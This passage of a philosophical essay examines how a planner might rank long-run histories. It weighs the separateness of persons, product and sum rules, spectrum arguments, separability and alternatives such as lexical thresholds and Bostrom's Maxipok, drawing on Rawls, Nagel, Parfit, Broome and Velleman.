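Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, bases an objection to utilitarianism on this contrast. One person can sensibly trade pain now for pleasure later. Rawls argues that a utilitarian applies this principle to a whole society, as if all its members were one person, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Thomas Nagel similarly objected in 1970 that the utilitarian chooses as if one person were going to live all the lives at stake (quoted in Otsuka, 2012, *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*).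 Robert Nozick added that a person used for others' benefit gets nothing in return that outweighs the sacrifice. Philosophers call the idea behind these objections the *separateness of persons*.

Rawls thinks balancing some people's losses against others' gains is even less justified between generations than among contemporaries. A utilitarian might demand heavy sacrifices from poor early generations for the sake of much richer later ones, who have no way to help them in return. Discounting may reduce the sacrifice to a tolerable level, but Rawls rejects it as a remedy because he thinks it has no ethical appeal of its own.

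Chappell and Meissner reply that the beneficiaries are separate people too, each with only one life. If no one could be made to bear a loss without compensation, governments couldn't tax high incomes to help people in need. Nagel himself later defended the idea that gains to some people can make up for losses to others, in *Libertarianism Without Foundations* (1981). He says this requires only ordinary beliefs, such as that harm to ten people is worse than the same harm to one.

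It is also unclear which rule the separateness of persons supports. In 1970 Nagel inferred that the worst-off come first from the claim that one person's gain can't compensate for another's sacrifice. McKerlie (1988), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, points out that Nagel never explained this step. McKerlie adds that anyone who bases equality on a refusal to balance gains against losses can hardly give total welfare even a minor role. Such a refusal would be too strict for a planner, since almost every investment in the future imposes a loss on somebody. A defender of the ban on offsetting needs the narrower claim that some losses are too severe for other people's gains to offset.

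The product rule doesn't express this claim either, because it accounts for when a loss occurs but not for who bears it. Suppose a planner scores a century with ten billion people by their average wellbeing, with a baseline of 1. A government destroys a minority of 100 million people, whose wellbeing falls to 0, and uses their land and property to raise everyone else to 1.1. The century's score rises to about 1.09, so the product rule ranks this history above the baseline, although nobody has compensated the minority.

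The product rule would also forbid the patient's operation, a sacrifice the patient would welcome, even though it allows a sacrifice that the victims would never accept. If each day of the patient's life is a period and the day of the operation scores 0, the product is 0 however many healthy days follow.

A planner could protect minorities by multiplying people's scores within each century as well, but then a single person at zero would reduce the whole history's score to zero. Every century so far has probably included at least one life that went as badly as a life can, so all histories would tie at zero.

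The objection is also stronger the longer a catastrophe lasts. Most survivors of a terrible year live to enjoy the recovery, much like the patient, but few people who live through the start of a terrible century see its end. The separateness of persons gives us reason to object to losses for which the victim is never compensated, above all early death, and a period's score measures these losses only roughly.

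Some losses may be too severe to offset even within one life. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, suggests that adding up benefits can go wrong within a life as well as across lives, and that the influence of Rawls and Nozick may have led philosophers to misdiagnose the problem. For example, someone might refuse ten years of torture however many mildly pleasant years would follow. If that refusal is reasonable, a ban on offsetting can be based on how bad the loss is, regardless of who enjoys the later gains, which is closer to the reasoning behind giving a catastrophe a score of zero.

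### Recovery and extinction

Suppose that one year scores 0 and each of the next 5,000 years scores 2. The product rule ranks this history equal to one in which humanity dies out in the year that scores 0, so it gives no weight to anything good in the lives of the people born over those 5,000 years.

In a third history, a dictatorship prevents the disaster but keeps every year's score at 0.01. Over 5,001 years the product is 10^−10,002, which is still above 0, so this history ranks above the recovery. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts a stable global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives. The product rule therefore ranks a permanent catastrophe above a temporary one, as long as the permanent one stays slightly above zero.

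A ban on offsetting doesn't require any of this. Perhaps 5,000 good years can't compensate the people who died, but the people who live in those years are separate persons too, and their lives matter whether or not they compensate anyone. Someone who accepts the ban can consistently rank recovery below the steady baseline and far above extinction.

A defender of the product rule could reserve zero for extinction and give every temporary catastrophe a positive score. Recovery would then rightly outrank extinction. But large enough later gains could offset any temporary catastrophe, which a score of zero had ruled out. And since humanity will presumably die out eventually, every complete history would include a zero and therefore have a total score of zero.

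### Reaching a catastrophe in small steps

Another argument against the ban starts from losses that almost everyone thinks later gains can offset. Imagine a series of plans for a century with ten billion people, each causing one more early death than the plan before it and making later centuries better. The first plan causes one early death, and some later gain, such as the end of a common disease, seems large enough to make up for it. The same seems true of the second death, and even of the five-billionth, if the gain can be as large as we like. But if every plan is at least as good as the one before it, a plan that kills 9.9 billion people is at least as good as one that kills nobody.

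This is a *spectrum argument*, a form that Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels made well known in the 1990s. It assumes that later centuries can always improve further, so a cap on scores could block it. But a cap would block it for the wrong reason, because the series would end when the later centuries reached the cap, regardless of how many people had died by then.

Under any rule that gives each history a number, either the conclusion is true or one of the steps is false. Under the product rule, the last step is false. Suppose the century's score is the fraction of those 9.9 billion people who survive, so it is 0 if they all die. If later centuries would otherwise score 1, raising 34 of them to 2 is enough to offset the deaths of all but one person. If that person dies too, the product is 0 and no later gain can offset the loss. The second-to-last death only halves the score, so doubling the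 score of one later century offsets it. It is hard to believe that the last death could matter so much more than the 9,899,999,999 before it.

A defender of the ban can reject an earlier step instead. The philosopher James Griffin argued that values can be *discontinuous*, meaning that enough of one good outranks any amount of another. On this view, a century in which most people can lead decent lives might outrank any amount of extra prosperity in centuries that are already going well. But it is hard to say where to draw the line. If the line is half of a population of ten billion, no gain can offset the five-billionth death, although some gain can offset the one before it.

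The defender may answer that the line is vague, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. This is plausible, but a planner still has to decide about borderline cases, and forbidding all of them would only move the sharp line to the edge of the vague region. A better answer is that some steps may not be small. At some point, one more loss might leave too few people to run the hospitals or bring in the harvest, and the society would collapse. The threshold would then depend on facts about the society.

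More radically, Temkin and Rachels took such arguments as a reason to question whether "better than" carries over from one step to the next. If it doesn't, the last plan could be worse than the first even if every step were an improvement. This would save the ban, but no assignment of numbers to histories could represent the ranking, so the planner would have to give up both the sum rule and the product rule.

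Chappell and Meissner report a different argument against thresholds, from Derek Parfit. He considers the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people applies this principle to each member in turn, everyone gains a year. If it gave everyone else the extra minute each time instead, everyone would gain about two years.

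Parfit's argument is weaker when applied to generations, because benefits flow only forward in time. Suppose each generation gives up a year of life per person so that people in each of the next million generations gain a minute. The first generation gains nothing. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so roughly the first half million generations lose more than they gain. Even if the policy produces a larger total, it doesn't leave everyone better off, and the early generations can still object that nobody has compensated them.

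### What period scores leave out

The sum and product rules both assume what John Broome calls *separability of times*, which means that the comparison between two histories depends only on the periods in which they differ. If they differ only in the third and fourth centuries, a planner can rank them without knowing how the other centuries went. This holds only when the histories are certain and, under the product rule, no shared score is zero.

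Ord's curve requires separability, and he notes that it excludes some views, such as valuing the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Without separability, a planner's choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient societies, which *Beyond Existential Risk* considers absurd.

Broome raises a problem for separability in *Population, separability, and discounting*. Most of us think the world has improved over the last two centuries because people live longer, but a planner who scores each moment separately could miss this. A population with a million births a year, in which people live to 40, has 40 million people alive at any time. So does a population with half a million births a year, in which people live to 80. If everyone is equally happy, every moment gets the same score in both populations, so any rule for combining the scores gives both histories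 the same overall score.

Period scores can hide a catastrophe in the same way. If a plague kills half the world's people and a high birth rate restores the population within ten years, the century's score might hardly fall, even though billions of people died decades early.

Broome's chapter *Separability of Lives* defends valuing each person's whole life and then combining those values, instead of scoring time periods. An early death then counts directly as a loss to the person who died. This approach better fits the separateness of persons. But the chapter defends it only for a constant population, and a catastrophe changes how many people will ever live.

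The order of good and bad periods may also matter. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman compares a life that begins in hardship and ends in success with one that begins happily and ends in misery. He thinks most people would judge the improving life better even if both contained equal amounts of wellbeing. Neither adding nor multiplying scores reflects this difference, since 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a sum of 10 and a product of 24 in any order.

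Giving later periods extra weight would not satisfy Velleman, because he thinks the value of a life depends on how its events are connected. He imagines a politician whose years of failure end in either an election victory or a lottery win. Both might make the politician equally happy from then on, but only the victory makes the earlier struggle worthwhile. Similarly, learning from a misfortune redeems it rather than merely offsetting it. Velleman also thinks some turns for the worse may be impossible to offset, however much wellbeing comes before or after.

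According to Dorsey (2015), many philosophers have taken the appeal of lives that improve over time as decisive evidence against adding up the moments of a life. *Well-Being and Time*, a book chapter with the same title as Velleman's essay, argues instead that we should add the good and subtract the bad, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. But it also defends two orders of value, one incommensurably superior to the other, so even someone who adds up a life can accept a threshold like Griffin's.

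Velleman's idea is a poor basis for banning offsetting across generations. A person can learn from a misfortune and go on to live better. If a society learns to prevent plagues because one of them killed half its members, the lesson may save later generations, but it doesn't make the plague any less bad for the people who died. The idea could even make offsetting easier, because a catastrophe at the start of an improving history would count for less than the same catastrophe at the end.

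### Four alternatives

A planner can protect people from temporary catastrophes without multiplying. The four plans below, each covering ten centuries, show how the main alternatives differ.

| Plan | First century | Each of the next nine |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 |
| Saving | 0.9 | 2 |
| Risk | 1, with a 1 percent chance of 0 instead | 2 |
| Ruin | 0 | 2 |

The next table ranks the plans under each rule. For the Risk plan, it uses the probability-weighted average of whatever the rule measures.

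| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Sum | Risk, Saving, Ruin, Steady |
| Product | Risk, Saving, Steady, Ruin |
| Concave sum | Risk, Saving, Steady, Ruin |
| Worst period first | Steady, Risk, Saving, Ruin |
| Lexical threshold at 0.5 | Saving, Steady, Risk, Ruin |
| 2 percent limit on catastrophe | Risk, Saving, Steady (Ruin is forbidden) |

A *concave sum* rescales each score before adding, so that extra points count for less in periods that are already going well. The version in the table adds 1 − 10^(−s) for each century with a score of s, so a century contributes 0 if it scores 0, 0.9 if it scores 1 and 0.99 if it scores 2. Steady gets 9 and Ruin gets 8.91, so the later gains don't offset the ruined century. But if both continued for another century, with Steady scoring 1 and Ruin scoring 2, they would tie, and a further century like that would put Ruin ahead. The planner who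 uses this sum therefore gives up lasting protection against later gains offsetting a catastrophe.

A concave sum also does little to respect the separateness of persons. Its closest counterpart in ethics is *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Otsuka argues that prioritarianism treats a choice about one person's uncertain prospects the same way as a conflict between two people. Similarly, a concave sum gives a ruined century the same extra weight whether its inhabitants live to enjoy the recovery or die before it begins.

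A planner who puts the *worst period first* ranks histories by their lowest score, which is the strictest of the power means, and uses the next-lowest scores to break ties. This planner ranks Ruin below Steady but also has to reject Saving, which lowers the first century's score by a tenth and doubles the scores of the other nine. Chappell and Meissner describe an equally strange result for people. If the worst-off person always came first, it would be better to give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth than to prevent a nuclear war that would start after that person had died.

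Rawls saw this problem. His *difference principle* favours the worst-off group in a society, but between generations it would require no saving, or too little to establish just institutions. He therefore asks people to choose a rate of saving without knowing which generation they belong to, assuming that every other generation follows the same rule. They would ask poor generations to save less than rich ones, with a limit on what anyone could demand of a generation. Such a limit might allow Saving and would surely exclude Ruin, but Rawls admits he can't say exactly where it lies.

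A *lexical threshold* applies the earlier two-step rule to all periods below a chosen score, here 0.5, rather than only to periods at zero, and breaks ties by the sum. No later gain can then offset a ruined century. If the empty centuries after extinction also count as below the threshold, extinction in the first century leaves ten centuries below it and recovery leaves only one, so recovery ranks higher. Of the alternatives, this one best fits the ban.

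Its drawback is an abrupt change at the threshold. Ten centuries at 0.5 outrank one century at 0.49 followed by nine at 2, although the first sequence sums to 5 and the second to 18.49. The planner also prefers Steady to Risk, and would even if the chance of ruin were one in a billion. Like the geometric expectation, this violates the continuity axiom. Rawls gives basic liberties the same kind of priority over welfare, but accepts that his priority rules will probably fail in the most extreme cases.

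A *limit on the probability of catastrophe* avoids such extreme caution. The planner rejects any plan with more than, say, a 2 percent chance of a ruined century and ranks the rest by their expected sums. This excludes Ruin and allows Risk. But the planner gives up the guarantee, because later gains can still justify a 1 percent chance of ruining the first century. Small risks also accumulate. A hundred independent choices, each with a 1 percent risk, have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, so the limit has to apply to the whole future instead of to each decision.

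Keeping the probability of catastrophe below a limit is different from making it as low as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *Maxipok*, the rule of thumb that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects with the case of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all later times. The future's expected value would be 99 percent of its value with no risk or loss if there were no world government, and 95 percent if there were one. A planner following Maxipok would still choose the world government, whereas a planner with a 2 percent limit could turn it down.

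Maxipok does not protect against a temporary catastrophe, because any outcome, including Ruin, counts as acceptable if it avoids existential catastrophe. A planner who wants to limit temporary catastrophes has to decide how low a century's score must fall to count as one. The limit would then not apply to a century just above that line, however similar it was to one just below.
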